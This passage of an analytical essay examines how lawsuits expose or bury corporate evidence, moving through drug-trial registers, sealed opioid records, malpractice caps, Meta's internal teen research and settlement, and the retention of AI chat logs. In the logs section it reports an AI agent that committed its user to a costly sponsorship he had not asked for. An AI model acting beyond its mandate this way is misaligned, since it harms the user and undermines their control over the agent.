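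GSK settled in August for $2.5 million without admitting it had broken the law. Under the New York Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, it had to post summaries of all the trials it had sponsored and completed since late December 2000, plus older ones that could affect a doctor's judgment. For drugs already on sale, new results were due within ten months. GSK's chief legal officer had to certify compliance every year for ten years. The register opened within days, starting with 65 trials of the diabetes drug Avandia.

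Nissen and Wolski (2007), in *Effect of Rosiglitazone on the Risk of Myocardial Infarction*, used GSK's register to look for heart attacks among people taking Avandia (rosiglitazone). They screened 116 trials and included 42. They found 35 of the 42 through the register, and 26 of those 35 had never appeared in a journal.

Nissen and Wolski found that the odds of a heart attack were 43% higher on Avandia than in the comparison groups, with a 95% confidence interval of 3% to 98%. They compared patients only with others in the same trial, then combined the results. In the raw totals, the heart attack rate was slightly lower on Avandia, at 86 of 15,560 patients (0.55%) compared with 72 of 12,283 (0.59%). Those totals are misleading because a single long trial supplied 2,895 of the comparison patients but only 1,456 of those on Avandia, and more people have heart attacks in a long trial whatever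 they take.

The Paxil suit probably prompted GSK to act when it did, and the settlement turned a voluntary promise into a duty with deadlines. GSK posted its paediatric Paxil results eight days after Spitzer sued, and it announced the wider register on June 18, two months before it settled. Thirty employees spent a month compiling the Avandia results, so they had probably started before the settlement too. American Medical News (2004) reported that GSK called the accusations "unfounded". The medical profession was also pressing for registers at the time.

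Most of the trials in the analysis came from the register, but GSK had to post only summaries there. Nissen asked for patient-level data, and GSK would provide it only if a GSK statistician did the analysis, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Staff Report on GlaxoSmithKline and the Diabetes Drug Avandia* (2010). Without patient-level data, Nissen and Wolski could not study when the heart attacks happened, and they warned that reclassifying a few events could change the result.

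GSK already knew of the risk. Its own pooled analyses in 2005 and 2006 had found increases of 29% and 31% in heart problems caused by poor blood supply, according to the Senate report. In May 2007 a reviewer leaked Nissen's manuscript to the company. A GSK statistician who checked it found "no statistical reason for disregarding the findings as presented". When the article appeared, GSK said publicly that it strongly disagreed with the conclusions. The FDA had also done a similar analysis, but the register made it possible for two outsiders to do the same work and publish it.

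Whether Avandia causes heart attacks is still uncertain. In the 2009 results of RECORD, GSK's largest heart-safety trial, the estimated increase in heart attacks was 14%, with a confidence interval from a 20% decrease to a 63% increase. The FDA restricted the drug in 2010 and began lifting the restrictions in 2013. Even if the 43% were right, the probability of causation for any one patient would be only 30%, too low for the patient to win under the doubling rule.

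Spitzer was suing over misleading information, so he never had to prove that Paxil had harmed a particular child. He also had no injured client who might have preferred a larger payment to disclosure. This may be why a $2.5 million settlement revealed so much.

GSK later paid a larger penalty for withholding data. In 2012 it pleaded guilty to failing to report Avandia safety data to the FDA, among other offences, and about $243 million of its fine was for Avandia. The drug's sales were nearly $3.4 billion in 2006, so that part of the fine equalled roughly 26 days of sales that year.

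### Evidence under seal

When the Senate committee published more Avandia documents in July 2010, GSK (2010) objected that they were taken out of context and were a small subset of the 14 million pages it had given to plaintiffs' lawyers. Most of what lawyers learn in discovery never reaches anyone else. The two sides exchange documents privately, usually under a *protective order* that forbids sharing them. A document normally becomes public only when someone files it in court, and even then a judge can seal it.

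West Virginia's suit against Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid painkiller OxyContin, shows how this works. Reuters' *How judges added to the grim toll of opioids* (2019) describes the case. The state sued in 2001, alleging that Purdue had misled doctors about how addictive the drug was. Purdue handed over thousands of pages, including sales-call notes. In 2004 the judge ruled that the evidence could persuade a jury, but he sealed it, and Purdue then settled for $10 million. The judge told Reuters that both parties had asked him to seal the evidence.

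At least 16 other judges let Purdue's documents stay sealed without explaining why. In Mississippi, a plaintiff's lawyer who had received more than 250 boxes of records asked to show 21 documents to the FDA. Purdue objected that they were trade secrets, and in 2010 the judge agreed. The Los Angeles Times published leaked records in 2016. The records showed that Purdue had sold OxyContin as a 12-hour drug while knowing that it often wore off sooner, which can cause withdrawal and encourage addiction. Hundreds of later suits drew on this material.

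People who leak litigation records take a personal risk. Eli Lilly settled more than 8,000 suits over its antipsychotic Zyprexa for $690 million in 2005, on terms that kept the discovery documents secret. Plaintiffs had alleged that Lilly failed to warn of weight gain and diabetes. David Egilman, an expert witness in related litigation, gave Lilly's records to The New York Times, which reported that the company had long played down these effects. Lilly threatened to seek criminal sanctions against him, and he paid the company $100,000. Lilly later pleaded guilty to illegally marketing the drug and agreed to pay $1.4 billion.

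Reuters also measured how common sealing is, using a method described in *Testimony of Dan Levine and Lisa Girion, Reuters News* (Levine and Girion, 2019). Software searched the records of 3.2 million federal civil suits filed between 2006 and 2016 and found sealed material in at least 65% of product liability cases. Reporters then read the dockets of 115 of the largest *multidistrict litigations* over products from the previous 20 years. In each, one judge handled the early stages of many similar suits, and together they covered nearly 250,000 cases.

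| What Reuters found in the 115 groups | Count |
|---|---|
| Sealed information relevant to health or safety | 55 (48%) |
| No explanation from the judge, among those 55 | 85% |
| Entire legal arguments about the strength of the evidence under seal | at least 31 (27%) |

Claims Journal (2019) gives the exact count as 55 cases. Reporters included a case only when public passages made the nature of the sealed material clear, so the true number could be higher. The count doesn't measure how important each sealed document was, and some of the documents may have contained real trade secrets or medical records.

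Secrecy is common because it suits both sides and the judge. Suppose a patient would settle for $1 million, and the documents in her case would help 20 other people win $1 million each. The company would gain by offering her $2 million to keep the documents secret, and her lawyer has to put her interests ahead of those of the other 20. The settlement also shortens the judge's docket. In the earlier cost model, the extra $1 million is spending on concealment, and it is legal.

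Protective orders have some justification. A West Virginia official told Reuters that the state had agreed to secrecy to get the evidence without a long fight. If every document in discovery became public, companies would resist harder and write less down. But this argument is much weaker for evidence of a continuing danger, and it does not explain why Purdue could keep 21 documents from the FDA. Protective orders can include exceptions for regulators. The US road safety agency published guidance for judges on these exceptions in 2016, and said that records released by a judge had helped it open an investigation into Goodyear tyres.

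The number of deaths that secrecy caused is much harder to estimate. Reuters counts 245,000 opioid overdose deaths in the 12 years before the leak. But that total includes deaths from other opioids, and some doctors would surely have kept prescribing OxyContin even if they had seen the records. Purdue says it always gave the FDA the information the agency required.

### Did liability prevent injuries?

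Discovery can expose a harm without making the next product safer. To measure whether liability prevents harm, researchers need places where liability changed for reasons unrelated to safety. American states are useful for this because they have capped damages for pain and suffering in malpractice suits at different times. If liability makes doctors more careful, injuries should rise after a cap.

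Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black tested this in five states that adopted caps between 2003 and 2005: Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas. They used a *difference-in-differences* design. Suppose preventable injuries rise from 10 to 12 per 1,000 patients in states with new caps and from 10 to 11 elsewhere. The researchers would attribute the extra one per 1,000 to the caps, assuming the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. They found that the caps were associated with higher rates of preventable harm in hospitals, according to AHRQ PSNet's *The deterrent effect of tort law* (2022). Relias Media reports that deaths did not rise.

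Frakes and Jena (2014), in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, also studied damage caps but found a smaller effect. They covered a longer period, using hospital discharge surveys from 1979 to 2005 and health surveys from 1987 to 2008, and estimated that existing liability rules improve the quality of care only modestly. One reason may be that malpractice law mostly judges doctors by what other doctors do, so those who follow custom have little to fear with or without a cap. Frakes and Jena found some evidence that doctors respond more when the law changes the standard of care itself.

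The two results are less contradictory than they look. The studies used different measures of quality and mostly different years, and a modest average effect is compatible with a clearer effect in five states. Caps reduce what a hospital pays per injury without removing its liability, so neither study shows what would happen if patients could not sue at all.

The Zabinski and Black result could also reflect better recording of injuries, a possibility that matters for AI. Their measures of harm come from the hospitals' own records. If a cap makes hospitals less worried about lawsuits, staff may write down more of the injuries that already happen, so recorded harm would rise even if real harm did not. Deaths, which are hard to leave out of the record, did not increase. That fits better recording, but it also fits a real increase in less serious injuries. I think some decline in care is the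 likelier cause, since hospitals record most complications for billing and treatment whatever the legal risk, but the data cannot rule out better recording.

Evidence from other fields doesn't settle the matter. Nearly a dozen studies have examined whether liability makes drivers safer, and Jotwell describes the results as mixed.

Gladys Mensing developed a severe movement disorder after taking a generic stomach drug for years, and argued that its label should have carried a stronger warning. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that generic makers could not be liable under state law for failing to change the label, because federal law requires them to use the same one as the brand-name drug. Two years earlier, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Court had allowed such claims against brand-name makers. A patient's right to sue could therefore depend on whether the pharmacist dispensed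 the brand-name or the generic version.

This should be a nearly ideal experiment, because the active ingredient is the same and only the liability differs. Researchers could compare how quickly warnings improved before and after 2011, for drugs with and without generic versions. Reports of side effects would be a less reliable measure because lawyers file many of them, as with Vioxx, and have less reason to file when they cannot sue. Reports could fall after a change like *Mensing* even if just as many patients were being hurt.

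### How far the drug cases apply to AI

Families suing AI developers face many of the same rules on discovery, sealing and settlement as those who sued Purdue. As in a multidistrict litigation, a single protective order in the coordinated ChatGPT suits in California could cover documents for a whole group of families. Users' conversations about suicide have a better claim to privacy than Purdue's sales notes did, but that does not make an internal safety test in the same file private.

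Drug plaintiffs could get evidence of causation more easily than AI plaintiffs can. Drug makers have to run controlled trials before they can sell a drug, and in the Vioxx case a later trial supplied the missing comparison with a placebo. AI developers also run randomised experiments when they give different users different versions of a product. These experiments could show whether one version harms people more than another, but only if someone tracked what happened to the users after they closed the app.

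The FDA also sees trial data that the public does not, which is how it came to question Merck in 2001. No American agency has to approve a chatbot before it goes on sale, so nobody outside the company may see a developer's internal results until a lawsuit begins. This makes discovery a more important source of information about chatbots than about drugs, and sealing it more damaging.

Finally, a Vioxx pill from 2004 was the same as one from 2000. Avandia didn't change either, so Nissen and Wolski could combine 42 trials of it conducted over many years. Chatbots change too often for their test results to be combined this way, so a register of AI safety tests would need to list the exact model version, its safeguards, the test, and all its results. An attorney general could demand such a register when settling with a developer, as Spitzer did with GSK, without first proving that the model had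 injured anyone.

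## Social media litigation and the fate of internal research

In August 2026, Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, settled claims by state attorneys general that its apps harm teenagers. It agreed to open its files to an outside auditor and to share data with a new research foundation. No law requires a social media company to run trials before it releases a product, so much of the evidence against Meta came from studies that its employees had chosen to do.

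### What Meta studied

Meta's researchers had been asking teenagers about Instagram for years. A 2019 presentation on American teenagers called addiction "common on IG" and found that older girls were the most likely to experience it. Another presentation reported that teenagers had "an addicts' narrative" about their use. In 2019, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg received an email with statistics on "problematic use", meaning use that people feel they can't control and think damages their lives. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cites all three documents in the *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026).

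Surveys like these record what teenagers believe Instagram does to them, but teenagers may be wrong about the cause, so experiments are better evidence. After research linked getting fewer likes to worse mental health in some teenagers, Meta ran an experiment in January 2020 called Project Daisy, which hid the number of likes on posts. Meta has long called the results inconclusive, according to Platformer's *Meta settles with the states over child safety failures*. The attorneys general presented evidence that Meta expected hidden like counts to cost it 1% of its advertising revenue, and that Meta then decided against making them the default.

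Plaintiffs say that another experiment, Project Mercury, showed causal harm. In 2020 Meta worked with the survey company Nielsen to see what happened when people stopped using Facebook for a week. They reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and compared themselves with others less. According to plaintiffs' filings that Reuters described in November 2025, Meta then called off further work and blamed the result on the "existing media narrative" about the company. The filings also say that a Meta researcher had written that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the company stopped the study because its method was flawed.

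Meta's objection has some merit, because people who give up Facebook know they have done so and may expect to feel better. But every study of this kind has that problem, and the result was not surprising. The economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues had already paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks and found small improvements in well-being. Outsiders can run such experiments without Meta's help, but they depend on the company for evidence about a single feature, such as Instagram's like counts, which they can't hide themselves.

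### The 2021 leak and its aftermath

In September 2021 The Wall Street Journal began publishing internal Facebook documents it had received from Frances Haugen, a former product manager there. According to one slide, Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. The company replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such issues. It added that for 11 of the 12 problems in the survey, more of the girls who were struggling said Instagram had helped than said it had made things worse. State attorneys general opened an investigation that year and sued in 2023.

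Meta "dramatically curtailed" its internal research and data sharing after the leak, Platformer reports. *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn* describes in detail how this worked. Sattizahn, who had spent more than six years at Meta, where he studied users of its virtual reality products, wrote these answers for senators after a hearing in September 2025. He says that lawyers ruled out some studies because it would be "risky" for Meta to have the data, told him not to analyse data in ways that might make the products look harmful, and limited which colleagues could see his findings.

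In one case, after a study found that VR caused emotional and psychological harm to some users, particularly women, a lawyer told Sattizahn to remove every survey question about emotion or psychological well-being. He says that when he objected, the lawyer answered, "I know, this is ridiculous, but we have to do it."

Meta disputes most of this. The replies below are the ones that Sattizahn's answers quote or describe.

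| Sattizahn's claim | Meta's reply | His response |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers decided which studies could go ahead and edited the results | Lawyers do not approve or reject studies and never edit results | With rare exceptions, they edited every report he published after the leak |
| Meta erased interview data about sexual harm to a child under 13 | Privacy rules require deletion of data collected from children under 13 without a parent's verifiable consent | The researchers interviewed the child's mother, who had consented, and collected nothing that identified the child |
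| Lawyers steered safety research away from evidence of harm | Meta has approved almost 180 studies of safety and well-being in VR since 2022 | The number is irrelevant if Meta designs the studies to avoid data on harm |

Sattizahn opposes Meta, and many of his examples concern VR rather than Instagram. But he and five other current and former employees gave Congress sworn declarations and thousands of pages of documents. Meta called their account "stitched together to fit a predetermined and false narrative". Its figure of 180 studies doesn't settle the dispute, because it doesn't show how many studies Meta refused or what researchers were allowed to ask in the approved ones.

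Researchers outside Meta also had limited access. In January 2024, two days before Zuckerberg testified to the Senate, Meta announced a pilot programme with the Center for Open Science, a non-profit, to share Instagram data for studies of well-being. According to Sattizahn, Meta can refuse a data request even after the Center has accepted a study, and the data leave out the posts and messages people saw. Some of the decline in data sharing began before the leak. In April 2021 Meta broke up the team behind CrowdTangle, a tool outsiders used to track popular posts.

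George Volichenko, a data scientist who worked on Instagram's teen well-being team from 2022 to 2023, testified that the team's findings had little influence. He noticed that only 0.165% of teenagers had turned on an optional reminder to take a break. His manager told him not to worry, because "the team exists partially to protect the company against the upcoming lawsuits", according to testimony Platformer quotes from Bloomberg. If that is right, the threat of litigation helped keep the team going but gave Meta little reason to act on what the team learned.

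### Four documents and the crime-fraud exception

Under the *crime-fraud exception*, attorney-client privilege does not cover advice that a client uses to commit a crime or fraud. A company can ask its lawyer in confidence how badly an old email will hurt it in court, but not how to forge the date on the email.

The District of Columbia sued Meta in October 2023 under its consumer protection law. The District's lawyers noticed four documents, among those Meta handed over, in which researchers passed on legal advice about their work. Meta demanded the four back, claiming they were privileged. They date from November 2022 to July 2023. By then, a federal court in California was already handling many related suits against Meta as a multidistrict litigation.

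Judge Yvonne Williams of the Superior Court of the District of Columbia read the documents and ruled for the District on October 23, 2025, in her *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*. But she rejected two of the District's arguments: that Meta had described the documents too poorly to claim privilege, and that Meta had given up the privilege through public statements, such as an executive's 2021 denial that the company commissioned research and then brushed it under the carpet. Williams held that such general statements had not revealed any legal advice.

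Williams accepted the argument based on the crime-fraud exception. In the District, the party invoking it must show probable cause to believe that the client consulted a lawyer for help with a crime or fraud, and that someone then misused the advice. Courts there also apply the exception to other serious misconduct that undermines the adversary system. She found that Meta's lawyers had "explicitly advised" researchers to "remove", "block" and "limit" their research to reduce the company's liability.

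Probable cause is a lower standard than "more likely than not", and Williams wrote in a footnote that she was not deciding whether Meta had committed any misconduct. Meta called the messages routine legal discussions and said that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health* (2025).

Williams refused to reconsider on January 5, 2026, saying that Meta could not use "sleight of hand" to recharacterise the messages (Curley 2026, *Meta Can't Revisit Order Blocking Clawback Of Attorney Docs*). A week later, the federal court in California reached the opposite conclusion about the same four documents. *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged* (Berman 2026) quotes the federal court's reasoning at length. Several of the documents concern MYST, a Meta study of teenagers.

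| Document | What it contains, according to the D.C. judge | What the federal court found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Advice to remove parts of the research showing that Meta knew teenagers were vulnerable | Staff discussed changing the MYST proposal but in the end did not |
| 3 | Lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health | Staff discussed redesigning MYST with lawyers, but the disputed messages did not mention altering evidence |
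| 4 | Legal advice on a presentation for executives about teenagers' exposure to harmful content | The slides changed, but Meta kept the earlier versions |

The federal court treated the alleged misconduct as destruction of evidence and found that nothing had been destroyed, since the versions from before and after the advice still existed. It ordered Meta to hand over the earlier versions and left the plaintiffs free to try again if these were missing. In May, Magistrate Judge Peter Kang made a similar ruling on a slide deck, according to Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026). The plaintiffs got the original slides but not the conversation with the lawyers who had wanted the slides changed.

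On January 15, a California state judge also ruled for Meta. Lawyers may advise a client in confidence on the direction of future research, how to describe findings and whether to publish them, as long as nobody destroys evidence or conceals it in litigation. Plaintiffs may still tell a jury that Meta changed or dropped a study, but they can't see the legal advice that may have led it to do so.

The courts disagreed partly because their law and procedure differed. Federal courts in California require proof that the exception more likely than not applies, whereas the District requires only probable cause. The federal court also considered sworn statements from Meta employees, which Williams had declined to do. The judges also asked different questions, with Williams focusing on whether the advice was meant to obscure Meta's liability and the California judges on whether evidence had disappeared.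 Under the California approach, it is risky for a lawyer to tell a researcher to overwrite a finished report. But advice to conceal a harm by never studying it stays privileged, because a study that nobody did leaves no evidence to destroy.

Williams's approach covers that kind of advice, but its limits are unclear. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice, a trade association of online businesses, argue in *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026) that almost any advice on reducing legal risk makes a claim harder to prove, so a test based on "obfuscating" liability could remove the privilege from ordinary legal work. They warn that companies unsure of their privilege may censor themselves instead of consulting a lawyer.

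This is a fair criticism of the test, but the brief also suggests that such advice is common. It describes lawyers who routinely review drafts for language that an opponent could use, and cites a guide for company lawyers called *Ten Steps to Avoid Creating the Internal Document from Hell*. Some of this makes documents more accurate, for instance by marking one employee's guess as a guess, but the practice also teaches employees to write with a future plaintiff in mind.

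Meta asked the D.C. Court of Appeals to intervene before the case ended. The court refused in July 2026, saying it would step in only if the record "clearly and indisputably foreclosed" Williams's conclusion, according to MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026). The refusal left her order in place but did not endorse her reasoning. The District joined the August settlement, so an ordinary appeal on the question now seems unlikely.

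### How design claims got past Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. If a video encourages a girl to starve herself, she generally can't sue Instagram for hosting it. Plaintiffs therefore sued Meta over features it had built itself. *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021) had shown that this could work. In that case, a federal appeals court allowed parents to sue over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed. The parents said the filter had encouraged their sons to drive recklessly.

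Design and content are harder to separate in a feed. An endless feed of dull posts would probably not keep anyone up late, so Meta can argue that any harm comes from what users post. Gonzalez Rogers accepted part of this defence in 2024 and limited the states' claims of unfair design to filters that alter a person's appearance, tools for restricting time on the apps, and Instagram's option to have several accounts.

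The states also claimed that Meta had deceived the public, and these claims depend on statements by Meta's own executives, not on user content. In 2021, for example, Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, told Congress, "I don't believe the research suggests that our products are addictive." Meta argued that such statements could not be knowingly false because social media addiction is not an established diagnosis. It also argued that what some employees believed doesn't show what an executive knew. In June 2026 Gonzalez Rogers left both points for trial. She cited the emails that Zuckerberg and Mosseri had received and Zuckerberg's testimony that Meta knew problematic use was a real issue for a meaningful portion of users.

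Internal research therefore helps plaintiffs show that an executive knew a statement was false. An experiment such as Project Daisy can also separate the effects of design from those of content, because it changes one feature while users go on posting as before. A company can respond by telling the truth about its findings, which removes the deception claim. It can also respond by keeping the findings from executives or not running the experiment.

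Appeals courts have mostly let the design claims proceed. In April 2026, the highest court in Massachusetts held that Section 230 does not automatically shield companies from claims about product design, according to *AG Campbell Reaches Landmark Settlement With Meta That Requires Design Changes* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2026). In August, the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit dismissed Meta's Section 230 appeal and refused to delay the states' trial, according to *Attorney General Bonta Celebrates Yet Another Court Order Denying Meta's Attempt* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). EPIC, a privacy group, notes that the Tenth Circuit has also rejected the argument that companies can appeal Section 230 rulings before a case ends. The Ninth and Tenth Circuit rulings concern when a company can appeal, so they leave open how far Section 230 protects design.

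AI developers have a weaker claim to this protection than Meta does, because a chatbot's answers are not posts by another user.

### Verdicts and the August settlement

K.G.M., who was 20 and said that her addiction to social media had begun in childhood, brought the first of the personal injury cases to reach a verdict. Her lawyers focused on features such as autoplay and the endless feed. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in her harm. It awarded $3 million in compensatory and $3 million in punitive damages, split between the two companies, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial. A Meta spokesperson said that teen mental health "cannot be linked to a single app".

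In June, the judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Meta filed a notice of appeal on July 7, and by mid-July YouTube was also challenging the verdict (So, 2026, *YouTube, Meta challenge jury on social media addiction verdict*). An appeal could decide how much of the design argument survives Section 230. The award is small for companies of this size, but thousands of similar suits are pending, and 3,000 awards of $6 million would total $18 billion.

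One day before the K.G.M. verdict, a New Mexico jury found that Meta's platforms harm children's mental health and safety. The penalty was $375 million, and Meta said it would appeal. In August, a court there ordered Meta to pay for a $567 million fund to reduce harm to young people.

Meta settled the first school district case, from Breathitt County, Kentucky, in May, before it reached a jury (Bloomberg Law's *Meta Sidesteps School Social Media Lawsuit* (2026)). The states' federal trial began in mid-August, and less than ten days later Meta settled with 52 attorneys general for up to $17.1 billion while denying the allegations (Bansal and Hendrix's *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (2026)). Gonzalez Rogers signed the consent judgment on August 26, the day the settlement was announced (PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026)).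 Texas settled separately for about $1 billion.

Only about $12 billion is guaranteed, roughly 27 days of Meta's 2024 revenue. The rest depends on whether TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept comparable payments and restrictions. Meta must limit teenagers to a combined two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram and block most of their access between midnight and 6 a.m. It must also hide like counts by default, more than six years after Project Daisy, and turn on the break reminders that hardly any teenager had chosen. Meta's own research had not been enough to bring about these preventive measures, and nobody yet knows how much harm they will prevent.

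The settlement also gives an independent auditor access to Meta's staff, systems, raw data and internal documents. The auditor will report to a committee of up to six attorney general offices. Meta must draw up a plan to correct any material weakness the auditor finds, but the auditor's other recommendations are not binding. New Mexico could not get similar enforcement terms in its own court order, according to *Independent auditor overseeing US Meta compliance seen as linchpin to deal* (Swift, 2026).

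JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reports that the auditor has access only to nonprivileged material. Meta could therefore still protect some sensitive discussions by involving lawyers. The public will get summaries of the findings. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the full reports will apparently stay confidential, which would leave parents unable to judge the data for themselves.

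Meta must also share data with an independent foundation for research on social media and well-being. This could weaken Meta's incentive to avoid studying harms, because outside researchers might find them anyway. But the data will come only from users who consent. Suppose 20% of teenage users use the platform compulsively, and they are half as likely as other teenagers to consent. Only about 11% of the teenagers in the foundation's data would then be compulsive users. Researchers could partly correct for this if Meta told them how users who consent differ from those who don't. It is still unclear how much freedom the researchers will have.

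The settlement doesn't cover claims by individuals and school districts, and several of those cases were due for trial in the months after August. It gives private plaintiffs no right to sue if Meta breaks the agreement. But some of the evidence from the states' case is already public, which should make it easier for private plaintiffs to prove what Meta knew.

### Did the lawsuits expose research or discourage it?

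Much of Meta's research became public because of litigation. The leak came first, but plaintiffs obtained the Project Mercury documents in discovery, and the states used internal emails and presentations as evidence. Gonzalez Rogers also refused to seal material cited in her June order when the only reason given was that a party considered it confidential or proprietary. Judges in the OxyContin cases had been much more willing to keep such evidence secret.

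The other reading is that Meta learned from this to produce less research that could be used against it. Sattizahn's account and the four documents both support it. Both readings can be true, because discovery exposes studies a company has already done, and the fear of discovery affects which studies it does next. The dated studies in the June order run from 2019 to 2023. If Meta has researched fewer questions since then, the missing research would mostly affect future lawsuits.

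Liability, concern about press coverage, and layoffs are all possible reasons for a decline in internal research. Meta stopped Project Mercury in 2020, before Haugen's leak and most of these suits, and the internal dispute about it concerned press coverage. Haugen's documents reached the public through a newspaper, so even a company that never expected a lawsuit had reason to restrict its research afterwards. Meta also laid off about 11,000 employees in November 2022.

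Meta also continued its research. In a 2023 Instagram presentation, 56% of the teenagers surveyed said it was difficult to manage their time on social media. Teenagers who said social media interfered with their lives were 2.1 times as likely to delete Instagram, which gave Meta a commercial reason to study the problem. The evidence so far suggests that legal risk changed which questions Meta asked and what its researchers wrote down, but it is much less certain whether it reduced the total amount of research.

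A list of every study Meta's researchers proposed, with its subject, its date and what happened to it, would help answer this. Suppose that Meta approved 40 studies of harm and 100 on other subjects each year before the leak, and 20 and 80 afterwards. A company-wide cut of 20% would have left 32 studies of harm, so something else must explain the missing 12. A drop in late 2021 would point to the leak, but one in late 2022 would be harder to interpret, because the federal suits were consolidated that October and the layoffs followed a month later.

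Comparing questionnaires from before and after legal review would show whether lawyers removed questions about harm, as Sattizahn says they did. The federal court has already ordered Meta to produce such versions of the four disputed documents. TikTok, YouTube and Snap would also make a useful comparison, since they faced many of the same suits without a leak on the scale of Haugen's. If their research on harm also shrank after 2022, litigation would be a more likely cause than the leak, though they may also have cut research after seeing what happened to Meta.

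The reasons for cancelling a study are harder to obtain, because they often appear only in privileged legal advice. AI developers may provide an earlier test that does not depend on such documents. In October 2025, two months after the Raine family sued, OpenAI published its estimate of how many users have conversations about suicide. If plaintiffs use that figure in court and OpenAI then stops updating it while still publishing other usage statistics, that would be some evidence for the second reading.

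## Logs, deletion and who holds the evidence

An AI system can record its own behaviour every time it runs, whereas a company has internal research only if it decides to do some. The firms behind the system decide how much of that record to keep and for how long.

### What an investigator would need

In March 2026 The New York Times reported that Sebastian Heyneman had asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Yao uses the incident to show what a court would have to reconstruct before dividing such a loss between the user and the firms involved.

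| Record | What it could show about the sponsorship | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | Whether Heyneman asked for more than meetings | The user and the firm that runs the app |
| Model version and settings | Which model negotiated the deal | The developer |
| System instructions (standing instructions that come before the user's request) | Whether the agent had to ask before spending money | The deployer |
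| Tool calls (commands to other software) and permissions | Which messages the agent sent, and what it had authority to do | Whoever runs the agent and, in part, the services it contacted |
| Safety flags | Whether an automatic check noticed the commitment | The developer or deployer |
| Staff decisions | Whether employees knew that agents overspent | The developer or deployer |

Records of staff decisions matter most for proving what a developer knew. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, think AI companies have left an unusually large paper trail about foreseeable risks, and they expect company lawyers to push for less candour. They add that developers could use their own warnings as evidence that they took the risks seriously.

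### How long the records last

At the end of 2025, the main providers' policies let users decide much of what was kept. OpenAI kept a ChatGPT conversation until the user deleted it, then erased it within 30 days unless it had a legal or security reason not to. Anthropic also erased deleted Claude chats within 30 days, but if its safety systems had flagged a conversation, it kept the conversation for up to two years and the safety scores for up to seven. Google erased Gemini conversations after 18 months by default, but kept them for up to three years if human reviewers had read them.

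The developer keeps fewer records of apps that other firms build on these models. By default, OpenAI kept these apps' inputs and outputs for up to 30 days, and some customers could arrange for it to store none. After the first month, someone harmed by a small company's companion app would therefore depend on that company's records.

An investigator who wants to test the model again also needs its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve, for as long as the company exists, the weights of every model it has publicly released. The weights are useful for this test only if someone also kept the system instructions and settings.

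Keeping logs for thirty days is long enough for some harms and far too short for others. Suppose a complaint stops the deletion, and each victim who has not yet complained has the same chance of doing so every day. If half of all victims complain within m days, a retention period of R days preserves the records of a fraction 1 − 2^(−R/m) of victims.

| Retention period | Half complain within a week | Half complain within six months | Half complain within two years |
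|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 95% | 11% | 3% |
| Six months | Nearly 100% | 50% | 16% |
| Two years | Nearly 100% | 94% | 50% |

A business whose database an AI agent has wiped will probably complain within days. Someone who has slowly become dependent on a chatbot may take years, and by then a 30-day deletion policy will have erased almost all the logs. Californians generally have two years to sue over a personal injury, so logs can be deleted 23 months before the deadline to sue.

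### Why routine deletion is usually lawful

*Spoliation* means destroying or failing to keep evidence that one had a duty to preserve. Courts have long punished it by assuming that the missing evidence would have hurt the party responsible. In *Armory v. Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy took a jewel he had found to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones. The goldsmith did not produce them, so the judge told the jury to assume they were of the finest quality. Lawyers now call this an *adverse inference*.

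The duty to preserve evidence begins when a party can reasonably anticipate a lawsuit or a government investigation, according to IADC's *To Have and to Hold* (2023), a paper from an association of defence lawyers. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can act on the loss of electronic data only if the party lost them because it failed to take reasonable steps to preserve them, and nobody can restore or replace them. If the loss hurts the other side, the judge may order measures to repair the damage. The judge can tell jurors to presume that the data were unfavourable, or decide the case against the party, only if it acted with "intent to deprive" its opponent of the evidence.

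Some federal courts used to allow an adverse inference for negligence alone. In a case against Chrysler, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2016) explained that the rule's drafters wanted to end this because inconsistent standards were making litigants spend too much on preservation. The car dealer suing Chrysler had discarded its old messages when it changed email providers. The court granted Chrysler's motion for sanctions but refused the remedy Chrysler had proposed.

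If a developer erases chats after 30 days and first hears from a family on day 60, a court would not reach the question of intent, because the developer had no duty to keep that particular chat on day 30. California, where many of the ChatGPT suits are pending, similarly protects parties that lose data through the routine, good-faith operation of a computer system. Routine deletion becomes risky once a dispute has begun. In *WeRide Corp. et al v. Huang et al* (2020), a trade secrets case between self-driving car companies, the defendants left automatic email deletion running and moved to an app with disappearing messages. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California imposed sanctions that ended their defence.

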